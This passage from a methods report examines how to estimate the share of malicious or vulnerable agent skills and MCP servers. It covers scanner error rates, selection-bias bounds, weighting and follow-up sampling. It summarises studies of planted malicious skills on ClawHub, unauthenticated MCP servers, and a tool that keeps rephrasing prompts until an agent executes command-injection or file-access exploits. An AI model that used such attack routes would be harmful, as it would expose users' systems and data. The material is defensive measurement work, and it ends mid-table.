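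Holzbauer and colleagues checked whether skills that both the Cisco scanner and GPT-5.3 rated as high risk still looked suspicious alongside the rest of their repositories. They started with 8,153 pairs of a skill and a repository containing it. They excluded skills from ClawHub, which have no GitHub repository to read, and skills in the top folder of a repository. They sampled 3,000 of the remaining pairs and could copy 2,887. A language model then read parts of each repository to judge whether the skill fitted the project and whether the project itself looked malicious. Only 15 of the 2,887 pairs, or 0.52%, remained suspicious.

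This is good evidence that most of the flags were false alarms, but the 0.52% is not a prevalence, and the last step could have missed malicious skills in several ways.

- It left out ClawHub, where attackers had planted hundreds of malicious skills in the campaign known as ClawHavoc.
- It rechecked only skills that both tools had flagged. On skills.sh, the Cisco scanner agreed with just 10% of GPT-5.3's flags, so most flagged skills never reached this stage.
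- The model saw at most 200 lines of the skill's instructions and the project's README file, plus 100 lines from each of up to three other files. An attacker could put the harmful part elsewhere, or write a README that makes it look normal.
- The 15 suspicious cases were ones where the skill matched its repository and the repository looked bad. A malicious skill slipped into an honest project would not fit that description. Another 121 combinations had a weak link to their repository or an immature one, and the researchers did not count these as suspicious on that ground.

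Two researchers also inspected a random sample of 20 flagged repositories by hand. Eighteen were still online, and both researchers judged all 18 benign. With a sample that small, as many as 15% of the flagged repositories could still be malicious.

### A human audit of ClawHub's scanners

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) measured the error rates of the three scanners that ClawHub uses: one based on a large language model (LLM), a static scanner that applies fixed rules, and VirusTotal. In the paper's June 2026 copy of the registry, 61,990 listings had a clear result from all three. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of these listings, but all three flagged only 446.

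For the audit, Xiong and Zhang needed the exact files the scanners had seen. Only 276 listings completely matched their archive of skill files from 20 March. Of these, 122 had at least one flag and 154 had none. Two annotators with backgrounds in software security reviewed 80 flagged and 100 unflagged listings without seeing the scanners' output, then discussed their disagreements. They decided that 69 of the 180 deserved a flag. Xiong and Zhang weighted the results to represent all 276 listings.

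The LLM scanner had a sensitivity of 61.06%, compared with 25.11% for VirusTotal and 21.67% for the static scanner. The annotators would have flagged 24.16% of the 154 cases that no scanner had flagged. That is about 37 cases, or roughly a third of all the cases in the pool that should have been flagged.

The Rogan-Gladen formula can use these rates to correct the flagged shares for the whole registry. Xiong and Zhang do not report the static scanner's total, so the table uses the share that Koc and colleagues found three weeks earlier.

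| Scanner | Share of registry flagged | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM | 36.9% | 61.1% | 18.7% | 43% |
| Static rules | 6.6% | 21.7% | 4.6% | 11% |
| VirusTotal | 7.8% | 25.1% | 15.5% | −79% |

All three rows estimate the share of listings that deserve a flag, but their results differ widely. The estimate is roughly 40% using the LLM scanner and about 10% using the static scanner. The VirusTotal estimate is impossible, because VirusTotal flagged 7.8% of the registry, only half its measured false-positive rate. Sampling error is unlikely to explain this, since even the low end of the 95% interval for that rate is 12.3%. The other two estimates are also uncertain. Within the interval for each scanner's specificity, the LLM scanner's estimate ranges from 35% to 49%, and the static scanner's from below zero to 25%.

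The most likely explanation is that the 276 cases do not resemble the registry as a whole. They make up less than half a percent of it, and all are skills that had not been updated between the March archive and June. The published rates imply that VirusTotal flagged about 19% of these cases, more than twice the share it flagged across the registry. It may flag older skills more often. Holzbauer and colleagues found that it flagged 36% of the ClawHub skills it had scanned by March, when the registry was much smaller. Whatever the reason, a false-positive rate from old, unchanged skills evidently does not apply to the rest of the registry.

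The figure also depends on what counts as a correct flag. In this audit, "flag" meant that a skill raised a definite concern, which could involve privacy, integrity or money, and that the concern warranted human review. It did not mean that the skill was malicious. So even if the 43% were right, it would mean that about two in five listings deserve human review.

A scanner can do well by one of these standards and badly by the other. In Koc and colleagues' data, VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills that the registry judged malicious but only 13% of those it judged suspicious. SkillSpector, an Nvidia scanner that looks for excessive permissions and unclear disclosure, flagged 7% of the malicious skills and 75% of the suspicious ones. The registry used the scanners' results in reaching its verdicts, so these percentages are not true sensitivities. But they suggest that VirusTotal would look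 worse if an audit's standard were "warrants review" than if it were malware.

### Error rates from benchmarks

Another way to measure error rates is to run scanners on a test set of skills known to be malicious or benign. Zhuang, Xing and colleagues (2026) did this with six scanners in *AgentTrap*.

| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged (of 91) | Benign skills flagged (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 0 | 0 |
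| Cisco, fixed rules | 26 | 5 |
| MalBench, fixed rules | 31 | 7 |
| MalBench with LLM | 44 | 3 |
| SkillScan with LLM | 50 | 4 |
| AgentTrap's own LLM judge | 80 | 2 |

VirusTotal's sensitivity and false-positive rate were both zero here, so the correction would divide by zero. VirusTotal could still be useful on a real registry, because only 10 of the 91 malicious skills in this test came from ClawHub. Zhuang and colleagues made the other 81 by adding attacks to popular harmless skills and redirecting the dangerous effects to dummy targets. Antivirus engines largely look for known files, web addresses and code patterns, so they are less likely to detect newly written attacks. The benchmark's own judge may have had an advantage, since the team that designed the attacks also wrote the judge's instructions. Zhuang and colleagues spread the malicious tasks across 16 kinds of harm instead of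 matching their natural frequencies, and they say the results do not measure how common each harm is.

Results from Cisco's scanner show how much the figure depends on the test. Three studies ran the scanner without its optional LLM. The last column applies each study's rates to the 14.0% that Holzbauer and colleagues reported for skills.sh, assuming they used the scanner comparably.

| Study | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Implied prevalence on skills.sh |
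|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and colleagues | 29% | 10% | 22% |
| Yang and colleagues | 36% | 12% | 8% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | 91% | 55% | Impossible (below zero) |

In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) found that the scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 benign ones. They counted a skill as malicious if its number of alerts reached a threshold chosen using other skills. Yang and colleagues used a stricter test, requiring at least one finding of high or critical severity. A scanner's sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold, so a published scan that does not state its threshold cannot be corrected for the scanner's errors.

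Even with a fixed threshold, a scanner's error rates can change with the source of the skills. *SkillScreen* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to detect malicious skills and tested it in two ways. On new kinds of attack, with benign skills from familiar sources, the model caught 95.6% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 3.3% of benign ones. On skills from sources absent from its training data, it caught 97.3% but wrongly flagged 36.0%. When estimating a rare weakness, this loss of specificity matters more than a similar loss of sensitivity would. If 1% of skills were malicious, the share of flags that were correct would fall from 23% to under 3%.

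Benchmarks may also make specificity look better than it is. Yang and colleagues removed skills that were risky but not malicious, or whose purpose was unclear, because the scanners do not treat these as separate categories. That makes sense for comparing scanners, but real registries contain many such skills. SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills they examined. Correcting that figure with the error rates they measured for SkillSpector gives a malicious share of 33%, 47% or 63%, depending on which of three language models the scanner runs on. All three are hard to believe, because another study could confirm only 157 malicious skills among nearly 100,000. SkillSpector probably has a much higher false-alarm rate on ClawHub than on the benchmark.

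Some scanners also return different results when run twice on the same skill. Yang and colleagues ran four LLM-based scanners three times each on the same skills with the same settings. On one set of skills from real registries, SkillSpector's verdict changed between runs for 57% of the skills and that of Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard for 64%, although their overall accuracy varied much less. Random changes like these need not bias a single scan of many skills. But if a registry rescans its skills and counts any that were ever flagged, its total will rise even if no skill changes.

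### Checking a random part by hand

Researchers can avoid borrowing error rates by measuring them in the population they want to describe. In two-phase sampling, they first scan everything and then check a random part by hand, including items that the scanner did not flag. The estimate is

prevalence = (share flagged × share of checked flagged items with the weakness) + (share unflagged × share of checked unflagged items with the weakness)

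Suppose a scanner flags 1,000 of 10,000 servers. Reviewers check 200 flagged servers and find that 60 are vulnerable, then check 200 unflagged ones and find 2. The estimate is 300 vulnerable servers among the flagged and 90 among the unflagged, or 3.9% in total. The unflagged estimate is the less certain of the two, because each vulnerable server found in that group adds 45 to the total. With 2 out of 200, the 95% interval for that group runs from about 10 servers to about 320. For a rare weakness, reviewers may have to spend most of their time on items the scanner didn't flag.

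Xiong and Zhang checked both flagged and unflagged skills, but only within their pool of 276. Trend Micro's sweep covered a much larger population, about 19,000 repositories for MCP servers, but its checking was incomplete.

An AI agent built on Google's Gemini produced the 17,558 flags in the first run. A second pass with the same model and a stricter prompt kept just over 15,000. Trend Micro then drew a random sample of 2,287 and gave it to an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept 438. People reviewed all 438 and confirmed 93 as exploitable. In more than half of the 438, the agent had ignored the context, for example by reporting that an attacker could write to a database when the server already allowed users to do that.

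The 93 confirmed cases are 4.1% of the 2,287 sampled flags, but no one checked the 1,849 flags that the Claude agent had discarded. Trend Micro assumed that the agent had kept between 60% and 100% of the real vulnerabilities, and this guess accounts for most of the width of its final range, 600 to 1,650. If the agent had kept only 60%, the discards would include 62 real vulnerabilities, or 3.4% of the total discarded. Reviewing a random 200 discards would have tested the assumption with little effort, since it should turn up six or seven real vulnerabilities at 60% and none at 100%.

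Trend Micro also applied the 4.1% to the wrong unit. It multiplied the rate by 19,000 repositories to get its central estimate of about 770, but 4.1% is a share of flags. About 15,000 flags remained after the second pass, which gives about 610 exploitable vulnerabilities, and some repositories have more than one. The confirmed cases appear to come from 68 repositories. Since the sample contained about 15% of the flags, the total should be at most about 450 repositories, or a little over 2% of the 19,000. This estimate leaves out any real vulnerabilities among the discarded flags. It also leaves out any that the first agent never flagged, because no one sampled the code it had passed as clean.

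## What corrections are possible, and what do they assume?

Suppose that 20% of an agent's users share a scan result, 15% of those results show a vulnerability, and the scanner makes no mistakes. Then 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% of all users are vulnerable and shared a result. The other 80% shared nothing, so the prevalence could be anywhere from 3%, if none of them is vulnerable, to 3% + 80% = 83%, if all of them are. Narrowing this range requires an assumption about the users who did not share.

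The economist Charles Manski worked out bounds of this kind in 1989. With a perfect scanner, their width equals the fraction of the population that nobody observed, so they are wide when few people share their scans. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, applied them to early coronavirus tests. By 6 April 2020, only about 0.5% of people in Illinois had taken a test, so the range for the infection rate was more than 99 percentage points wide. The bounds from agent scans are probably similarly wide. If 2% of users share their scans and 15% of those users are vulnerable, the prevalence could be anything from 0.3% to 98.3%.

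Assuming which group is more vulnerable narrows the range. Doctors mostly tested people with symptoms or known contacts, so Manski and Molinari assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people. If non-sharers are no more vulnerable than sharers, the range in the 20% example shrinks to 3% to 15%. If they are at least as vulnerable, it is 15% to 83%. For agents, some motives for sharing suggest that sharers are more vulnerable than non-sharers and others suggest the opposite, so it isn't clear which assumption is right.

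Correcting for test errors also requires an assumption, which affects the estimate. Manski and Molinari assumed that 10% to 40% of negative results were wrong, which gave an upper bound of 51.7% for Illinois. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, objected that under this assumption the upper bound could never fall below 40%, even if every test came back negative. Stoye instead assumed that the test caught 70% to 95% of infections, and got an upper bound of 27.9% from the same data. For scanners, too, it is safer to put limits on sensitivity than to guess how many clean results are wrong, because that number depends on the prevalence one is trying to estimate.

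### Limiting the selection ratio

An analyst can also assume that selection is not too extreme in either direction. In the example, the odds of vulnerability among sharers are 15/85, or 0.176. Dividing these odds by the selection ratio gives the true odds.

- If vulnerable users are three times as likely to share as others, the true odds are 0.176 / 3 = 0.059, and the prevalence is 0.059 / 1.059 = 5.6%.
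- If they are one third as likely to share, the true odds are 0.176 × 3 = 0.529, and the prevalence is 0.529 / 1.529 = 34.6%.

A selection ratio between one third and three therefore implies a prevalence between 5.6% and 34.6%. Other limits give other ranges:

| Assumed selection ratio | Range for the prevalence |
|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 15% |
| 1/1.5 to 1.5 | 10.5% to 20.9% |
| 1/2 to 2 | 8.1% to 26.1% |
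| 1/3 to 3 | 5.6% to 34.6% |
| 1/10 to 10 | 3.0% to 63.8% |
| No limit | 3.0% to 83.0% |

With a ratio of 10, the formula gives a lower end of 1.7%. But 3% of all users have shared a vulnerable result, so the prevalence can't be below 3%.

Stoye's method is similar but limits the ratio of the odds of being tested, rather than the ratio of the probabilities. The two ratios are almost equal when few people share. At a 20% sharing rate they differ somewhat, and an odds ratio between one third and three gives a range of 7.4% to 30.7%. In Stoye's data, the upper bound for Italy on 24 April 2020 was 16.9% if infected people had at least the same odds of being tested as others. Changing only this assumption lowered the bound to 9.4% if their odds were at least twice as high, and to 5.1% if they were at least five times as high.

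Surveys where researchers also have data on the people who didn't answer could help justify a limit of three. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) used official records for everyone invited to a Norwegian survey about work during the 2020 lockdown. Among people offered the largest reward for answering, about 68% of respondents had been employed before the lockdown, compared with 57% of the population. That implies a selection ratio of about 1.6. The largest errors in the vaccination surveys imply a ratio of about 2.

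These are only rough guides for agents, since firms have stronger reasons to hide bad results. An employer that scans every machine could provide better evidence by inviting its developers to share their results publicly, then comparing the sharing rates of those with and without vulnerabilities. The limit also has to suit the reporting channel, so a limit of three would be wrong for a forum where nobody posts clean scans.

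### Weighting

Weighting uses what sharers reveal about themselves. In post-stratification, the simplest form, an analyst divides users into cells by characteristics such as agent product, version, firm size and country. The analyst then finds the vulnerable share in each cell and averages these shares according to the size of each cell in the population. Here is the same example with two hypothetical products:

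| Cell | Share of population | Share of sample | Vulnerable in sample | Weight per result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A, current version | 40% | 60% | 10% | 0.67 |
| Product A, old version | 15% | 10% | 20% | 1.5 |
| Product B, current version | 20% | 20% | 15% | 1 |
| Product B, old version | 25% | 10% | 40% | 2.5 |

The unweighted average is 15%. The weighted average is higher, at 4% + 3% + 3% + 10% = 20%, mostly because users of the old version of Product B make up a quarter of the population but only a tenth of the sample.

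The population shares have to come from outside the sample, for example from a vendor's licence records. Adding three firm sizes and twenty countries would turn the 4 cells into 240, many of them nearly empty. In that case, analysts usually estimate each sharer's probability of sharing from all the characteristics and weight that sharer's result by the inverse of the probability. *Adjustment for Biased Sampling Using NHANES Derived Propensity Weights* (2021) points out two limits. People with a low estimated probability get large weights and can have undue influence on the overall result. And if a group never volunteers, weighting can't correct for its absence.

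All of these methods require that, within each cell, sharing is unrelated to vulnerability. Statisticians call this condition "missing at random". It fails when people share for an unrecorded reason that is related to vulnerability.

Suppose a weighting cell contains 1,000 agents, of which attackers recently targeted 100. Sixty of the targeted agents are vulnerable, as are 90 of the other 900, so the true prevalence is 15%. Half of the users of the targeted agents share a scan, but only a tenth of the other users do. The sample then contains 50 targeted agents, 30 of them vulnerable, and 90 others, 9 of them vulnerable. The estimated prevalence is therefore 39 out of 140, or 28%. Weighting can't correct this error, because all 140 results are in the same cell and get the same weight.

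If the sharers had recorded whether they had been attacked, the analyst could split the cell by attack status and get the right answer: 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10% = 15%. But the analyst would also need to know that attackers had targeted 10% of all agents in the cell, including those of users who shared nothing.

*Survey estimation under informative nonresponse with follow up* notes that respondents' data alone cannot show whether the condition holds. Weighted results have often been poor when researchers could check them against outside figures. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) weighted an opt-in survey by estimated probabilities of taking part. The weighted estimates had an average error of 9.1 points, slightly worse than the 8.7 points from a simpler weighting. A survey based on random addresses had an average error of 2.5 points.

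Weighting can make the bias worse. In the Norwegian survey, the high-reward group's answers overstated job losses by 2.1 points before weighting and by 4.6 points after Dutz and colleagues weighted them by age, gender, immigration status and schooling. This can happen if the few respondents from an under-represented group are unusual for that group, because weighting then multiplies their influence.

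A weighted sample can also look more informative than it is. Analysts often report an "effective sample size", which reduces the actual sample size to account for uneven weights. If the table describes 20,000 results from 100,000 users, the effective sample size is about 15,200. But *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that this figure, unlike Meng's, doesn't account for any selection bias that remains after weighting.

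Software companies can get some of the information they need for weighting from users who decline full sharing. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, asked whether the 3% of users who had opted in to sharing detailed performance data resembled the rest. It could compare the two groups on a few basic facts that nearly all installations sent by default, such as the operating system, browser version and extensions. Basic usage data from a security scanner could serve the same purpose.

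Chen, Hartmann and West (2022), in *Differentially Private Propensity Scores for Bias Correction*, propose a method for users who would object even to that. The company first sorts the full sharers' data into clusters, then sends the sorting program to the other users. Each user's machine works out which clusters the user resembles and returns a single cluster number, chosen partly at random to protect privacy. From these answers the company estimates how common each cluster is and reweights the full sharers. For agents, a cluster might be "many MCP servers and access to a command line". The method assumes that full sharers and others in the same cluster are alike, so an unrecorded attack would still bias the result. The estimate also misses users who won't send even the cluster number.

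### Selection models and random invitations

A selection model is meant to correct for unrecorded causes as well. The version that economist James Heckman developed in the 1970s uses one equation to predict whether a user shares and another to predict the outcome, which here is whether the user's agent is vulnerable. It also estimates how strongly the unrecorded influences on the two are correlated. To be credible, the model needs an instrument, which is something that changes sharing without changing vulnerability. One example, from *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024), is randomly assigned rewards for responding.

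Suppose a company randomly splits its users into two large groups. It sends one group a plain invitation to share a scan, and 10% accept, of whom 12% are vulnerable. It offers the other group a reward for sharing, and 20% accept, of whom 15% are vulnerable. Because the groups were alike, the difference between 12% and 15% is evidence of selection. If the reward deterred nobody who would have shared without it, it brought in an extra 10% of users. The percentage of these extra users who are vulnerable is (0.20 × 15% − 0.10 × 12%) / 0.10 = 18%.

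More reluctant users therefore seem to be more vulnerable, but 80% of users still haven't shared. If their vulnerability stays at 18%, the overall prevalence is 17.4%. If it keeps rising linearly with reluctance, the prevalence is 39%. We can't tell from the experiment which is right. Heckman's model gives a single answer by assuming a particular mathematical form for the unobserved part.

Dutz and colleagues tested such models on the Norwegian survey. Statistics Norway had invited a random sample of adults and varied their chance of winning a prepaid card worth about $110 from zero to 10%. About 46% of people with no chance of winning completed the survey, compared with about 52% of those with the highest chances. The table shows the estimates of employment before the lockdown that different methods would have produced from the survey participants alone.

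| Method | Estimated employment rate |
|---|---|
| Manski's bounds | 30% to 83% |
| The same bounds, using the random rewards | 34% to 83% |
| Selection model with a straight line | 77% |
| Heckman's selection model | 83% |
| True rate, from official records | 57% |

The models failed because people had different reasons for not answering. The reward attracted people who were more likely to have jobs than those who answered without a reward, so the models predicted that the remaining people were even more likely to have jobs. But many of them had probably never seen the invitation, and people who answered only after a reminder were less likely to have jobs than earlier respondents. Dutz and colleagues built a model that separated people who declined from people who hadn't noticed the invitation, and its estimates were closer to the truth.

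Firms that use agents may differ in a similar way. Some will decline to scan because they expect bad results, while others have agents that nobody remembers. A reward might persuade the first group to scan, but researchers would still learn little about the forgotten agents.

Instruments also tend to be weak. In the survey of researchers for *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), a reward and two reminders more than doubled the response rate, from 1.9% to about 4.5%, but over 95% of those invited still did not answer.

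A stronger case is a household survey in Botswana that assigned interviewers at random. Some interviewers were probably better at persuading people to take an HIV test, but an interviewer could hardly affect whether someone was already infected. *A Multiplicative Instrumental Variable Model for Data Missing Not-at-Random* (2025) used these differences to estimate that 38.4% of the people who weren't tested had HIV, compared with 21.4% of those who were. If that is right, infected people's odds of being tested were a little under half those of uninfected people. A similar estimate for agents could justify a limit on the selection ratio.

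*Instrument, Variable and Model Selection with Nonignorable Nonresponse* (2025) shows in simulations that choosing the wrong instrument can seriously distort estimates. Firm size would be a poor instrument for agents because it probably affects both sharing and security. Even a random reward fails as an instrument if users fix their set-ups before scanning or create a harmless agent just to collect it.

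Software makers already invite users to share data, and these invitations could serve as instruments. In October 2023, the Go programming language team added optional usage reporting to one of its tools. Findley (2024), in *Telemetry in Go 1.23 and beyond*, reports that around 100 users turned it on after the launch, almost none of them on Windows. The team then showed a prompt to 5% of people using Go in the code editor VS Code, and participation grew to about 1,800 users a week, with a new skew towards VS Code users. Findley does not say how many people saw the prompt, so the acceptance rate is unknown. A scanner company that recorded who saw such a prompt could compare the results of prompted and unprompted users.

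Changing the default setting for a random group can work better than a prompt. For Firefox 41, Mozilla planned to turn on data collection by default for 5% of users of the public release. If nearly everyone in such a group leaves the setting on, the result is close to a random sample and needs little modelling. But users may object. The Go team originally wanted its reporting on by default, but changed the plan after many users raised concerns.

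Data can also go missing after users agree to share. *Trustworthy Experimentation Under Telemetry Loss* (2019) describes an experiment at Microsoft in which a bug stopped the software from reporting users who abandoned its opening screen. Those were the users who mattered for measuring engagement. A similar gap would occur if an agent crashed during an attack or the attacker turned off reporting.

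### Following up some of the non-sharers

A more direct solution is to examine a random sample of the non-sharers. Hansen and Hurwitz proposed this for postal surveys in *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (1946). Interviewing everyone who ignores a questionnaire is expensive, but a random subsample can represent the rest.

For example, a company invites 1,000 customers to share a scan. Two hundred do so, and 30 of them (15%) are vulnerable. The company then picks 80 of the 800 non-sharers at random, persuades all of them to allow a scan, and finds that 20 (25%) are vulnerable, which implies about 200 among the 800. The estimated prevalence is (30 + 200) / 1,000 = 23%, with a 95% interval of roughly 16% to 30%. This estimate requires no assumption about why customers shared, and it shows that the 15% rate among sharers understated prevalence.

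Getting all 80 to agree is difficult. If only 60 do, and 15 of them are vulnerable, Manski's bounds apply to the 20 refusals, and the overall prevalence could be anywhere from 18% to 38%, before allowing for sampling error. That range is much narrower than the 3% to 83% without any follow-up, but the refusals still leave it wide, so persisting with a small group can be more useful than making another general appeal.

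A follow-up survey can get a high response rate even from people who did not answer the first one. *A Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response* describes a postal survey in two American states with response rates of 27% and 39%. The researchers drew 1,300 non-respondents at random, offered them money and a shorter questionnaire, and got answers from over 90%. These answers could reveal biases that could not be detected from the roughly 53,000 original responses alone. For agents, the equivalent of a shorter questionnaire might be a scan that runs locally and returns only a yes or no.

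Statistical agencies also follow up only a random subsample of nonrespondents to save money. Mather, Boulet and Brennan (2024), in *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys*, describe how the Canadian Social Survey did this with telephone follow-up on two occasions. *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs* considers business surveys in which small firms in effect opt in. Following up a random subsample of the firms that don't respond keeps some of the advantages of a random sample.

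The company in the example could do this because it knew whom it had invited, but nobody can draw a random sample of people who decided not to post on a forum.

### Adding volunteers to a random sample

Someone with a large volunteer sample and a list of the whole population can use much the same calculation. Čiginas, Burakauskaitė and Kim (2026), in *Toward design-based inference for data integration*, count the volunteers as they are and take a random sample only from everyone else. The volunteers then represent only themselves, so it doesn't matter why they volunteered.

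Čiginas and colleagues simulated a population of 10,000 in which about 7,000 volunteered, and sampled about 1,200 of the rest. When volunteering depended on the quantity they wanted to measure, the standard weighting methods overestimated the total by about 4.6%. Their method had almost no bias, and its typical error was about 0.4%. A random sample of about 1,200 from the whole population, without the volunteers, had a typical error of about 1.9%. When volunteering depended only on recorded characteristics, the standard methods also worked well.

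The volunteers were valuable because they made up 70% of the population. If a fraction *f* has volunteered, the random sample is needed only to describe the remaining 1 − *f*, which multiplies the standard error by 1 − *f*. If volunteers and others vary about equally, this has the same effect as making the random sample 1/(1 − *f*)² times as large. The table shows the effect for a random sample of 400.

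| Share who volunteered | Equivalent random sample without volunteers |
|---|---|
| 70% | 4,444 |
| 20% | 625 |
| 2% | 416 |
| 0.1% | 401 |

If 20,000 of a million agent users volunteer, their reports improve the estimate about as much as 16 extra random scans would. The reports may still help in planning the random sample, for example by showing which kinds of set-up vary most and so need more scans.

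Volunteers' data can also be used to represent people who did not volunteer. *Pretest estimation in combining probability and non-probability samples* (2023) first tests whether the volunteer sample agrees with a probability sample. If they agree, pooling them can reduce the error, because the gain in precision may outweigh a small bias. If they clearly disagree, it is better to leave the volunteers out almost entirely.

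A small random sample is bad at detecting disagreement with the volunteer data. Suppose the true prevalence is 10% and the volunteers show 14.2%, as in the earlier example. A random sample of 400 scans has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so it would often reveal the 4.2-point gap. With 50 scans, the standard error is 4.2 points, and the gap would usually look like chance. The test is therefore least reliable when the random sample is small, which is also when the volunteer data seem most useful.

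Analysts can also drop only some of the volunteers. *Thresholding Nonprobability Units in Combined Data for Efficient Domain Estimation* (2025) removes those who look unlike anyone in the random sample, because there is little information for estimating how likely they were to volunteer. In a study of corporate users, this might exclude a hobbyist running thirty experimental agents. Removing unusual volunteers can reduce the errors they cause, but the analyst still has to assume that the recorded characteristics explain why the remaining volunteers took part.

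## What do researchers' scans of public systems add?

The corrections so far all required owners to cooperate, at least by agreeing to a scan. Researchers can probe servers on the open internet or read code in public repositories without asking the owners. Owners then cannot withhold bad results, and the scan can include systems whose owners would never run a scanner themselves.

But researchers can scan only systems that are public and reachable. For these scans, the selection ratio is the chance that a vulnerable system is visible divided by the chance that a system that isn't vulnerable is visible. This ratio can be far from 1, because researchers can easily find and test a server that requires no password but can't see the tools on a server that requires one.

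### Servers on the open internet

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied MCP servers that agents reach over a network. They searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected devices, and found 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each address MCP's opening message, and 7,973 replied as an MCP server should. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools without requiring credentials. Another 29% relied on fixed tokens or keys, and 30.45% used OAuth, a standard that lets a user log in and grant a program limited access to an account.

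An open server is not necessarily dangerous. The researchers examined a random sample of the open servers, and most were tests or demonstrations. But one gave strangers access to more than 5,000 internal company records, including customers' names and addresses.

Zhou and colleagues also tested OAuth servers for flaws and found at least one in each of the 119 they could test. They started with 2,428 servers, but the test required servers that let new clients register automatically, and only 1,118 advertised this. Removing 387 duplicates and 32 servers that needed no login left 699. The researchers could not test 580 of these, including 316 behind strict corporate access controls, so Manski's bounds on the share of the 699 with a flaw are 17% and 100%. The most common flaw, found in 114 of the 119, was in automatic registration itself, so servers without that feature cannot have it.

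Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, drew on eleven sources, including FOFA, Shodan, a similar search engine called Censys, public records of website certificates, and directories of MCP servers. Four runs in July 2026 found 640 working servers. Padilla tested 414 of them with a program that sends mild versions of real attacks, and 380 (91.8%) had no OAuth layer. A server without OAuth may still require a key, although Padilla at one point calls this the rate of "unauthenticated servers". In the only run with a published count, 106 of 464 servers (22.8%) exposed tools without requiring any credentials.

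Padilla's servers were more likely than Zhou and colleagues' to lack OAuth (91.8% against 69.55%) but less likely to be open without any credentials (22.8% against 40.55%). Selection could explain much of the OAuth gap. Padilla did not test servers that answered the opening message with an authentication error, which is how a server with OAuth normally responds to a client without credentials. If the two populations were otherwise alike, servers without OAuth were about five times as likely as those with it to end up in Padilla's tests.

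Both studies also missed many servers. A Censys search in May 2026 returned about 21,000 MCP endpoints, and Padilla's 640 would be 3% of that. The true total may be lower, since only 28% of Zhou and colleagues' candidates were live MCP servers. Zhou and colleagues warn that the search engines they used may miss servers behind firewalls or on private networks. Those servers could be better protected than average, or they could be less protected because a company that trusts its firewall may not require logins. Neither study covers servers that run on a user's own machine, which Padilla says may be the majority.

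### Servers that disappear

Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were unreachable on 24 July. Some may have come back later, since Padilla's explanations include laptops going offline and hosting services restarting. Even so, a count on one day can differ greatly from a count over a month.

Suppose a network has 300 permanent servers and, at any time, 100 temporary ones that are each replaced after three days. One tenth of the permanent servers and half of the temporary ones are vulnerable. On any given day, 80 of 400 servers (20%) are vulnerable. Over 30 days, the network runs 1,000 different temporary servers, so 530 of 1,300 servers (41%) are vulnerable. An attacker would find the 20% rate on any one day, while the 41% rate describes how safely people deploy servers.

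Padilla's data seem to have the opposite bias, because servers with a critical rating disappeared less often (9 of 41, or 22%) than the others (184 of 423, or 43%). If critical servers generally last longer, a one-day scan overstates their share of all deployments. Turnover this fast is also a problem for any method that compares two lists and assumes the population hasn't changed.

### Code in public repositories

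Other researchers scan source code instead of live services. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) scanned 39,884 public repositories of MCP servers for three kinds of flaw that let an attacker run commands, make the server fetch addresses the attacker chooses, or reach files outside the permitted folder. The program first traced whether text given to a tool could reach a dangerous operation. It then started the server in isolation, connected an agent to it, and kept rewriting a plain-language request to get the attack to work.

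The program confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities with working exploits. So far, 67 have identifiers in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. One was in Bytebot, an open-source agent that operates a computer. A request to save a file could give an attacker full control of the agent's container.

Even if each of the 106 vulnerabilities was in a different repository, they would affect only 0.27% of the repositories. That is closer to a minimum than an estimate, because it leaves out flaws that were already public, other kinds of flaw, and servers that would not start. Sun and colleagues do not report how many servers failed to start. The number of successful exploits also depends on the attacker's tools. On a test set of 130 servers with known flaws, the program succeeded on 120 when it used the model GPT-5.4. With various pairings of five other models, it succeeded on 0 to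 88, partly because one of those models usually refused to write attacks.

In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) read the configuration files of coding agents without running anything. They found 9,295 candidate repositories through GitHub topics, mentions in project descriptions, curated lists and plugin marketplaces. After exclusions, they had 2,660 set-ups with at least two types of component, such as skills and MCP servers, and 511 collections of skills. Of the 2,660 set-ups, 409 (15.4%) had a security exposure. They either named an MCP package without fixing its version, so a later and possibly malicious release could run in its place, or approved a broad range of commands in advance.

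The results also depend on the choice of denominator. Packages without a fixed version appeared in 9.8% of all set-ups, but in 24.5% of those that configured any MCP server. Kapner and colleagues also excluded 2,955 repositories because they contained only instruction files or too few components. If they had kept these and found no exposures in them, the 15.4% rate would have been 7.3%. They make no claim about set-ups in general and give no confidence intervals, because their search favoured people who advertise their agent tooling. Such people might tidy their files before publishing, or might experiment more than others.

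A registry comes closer to a complete list. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, downloaded the official MCP registry in August 2026 and searched the servers' code for risky patterns. The registry listed 21,643 servers, but Kraishan could get code for only 14,353, about two thirds. Of those, 11.1% had at least one high-severity pattern, or about 7.6% after a correction for false alarms. The share for the whole registry could be anywhere from 5% to 39%, depending on how many of the remaining servers have such a pattern.

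### Why the rates cannot be averaged

The table groups the main results by type of evidence. It adds *MCP-in-SoS* (2026), which ran three automated code analysers on open-source Python MCP servers.

| Evidence | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploit | Sun and colleagues | 106 vulnerabilities in 39,884 repositories |
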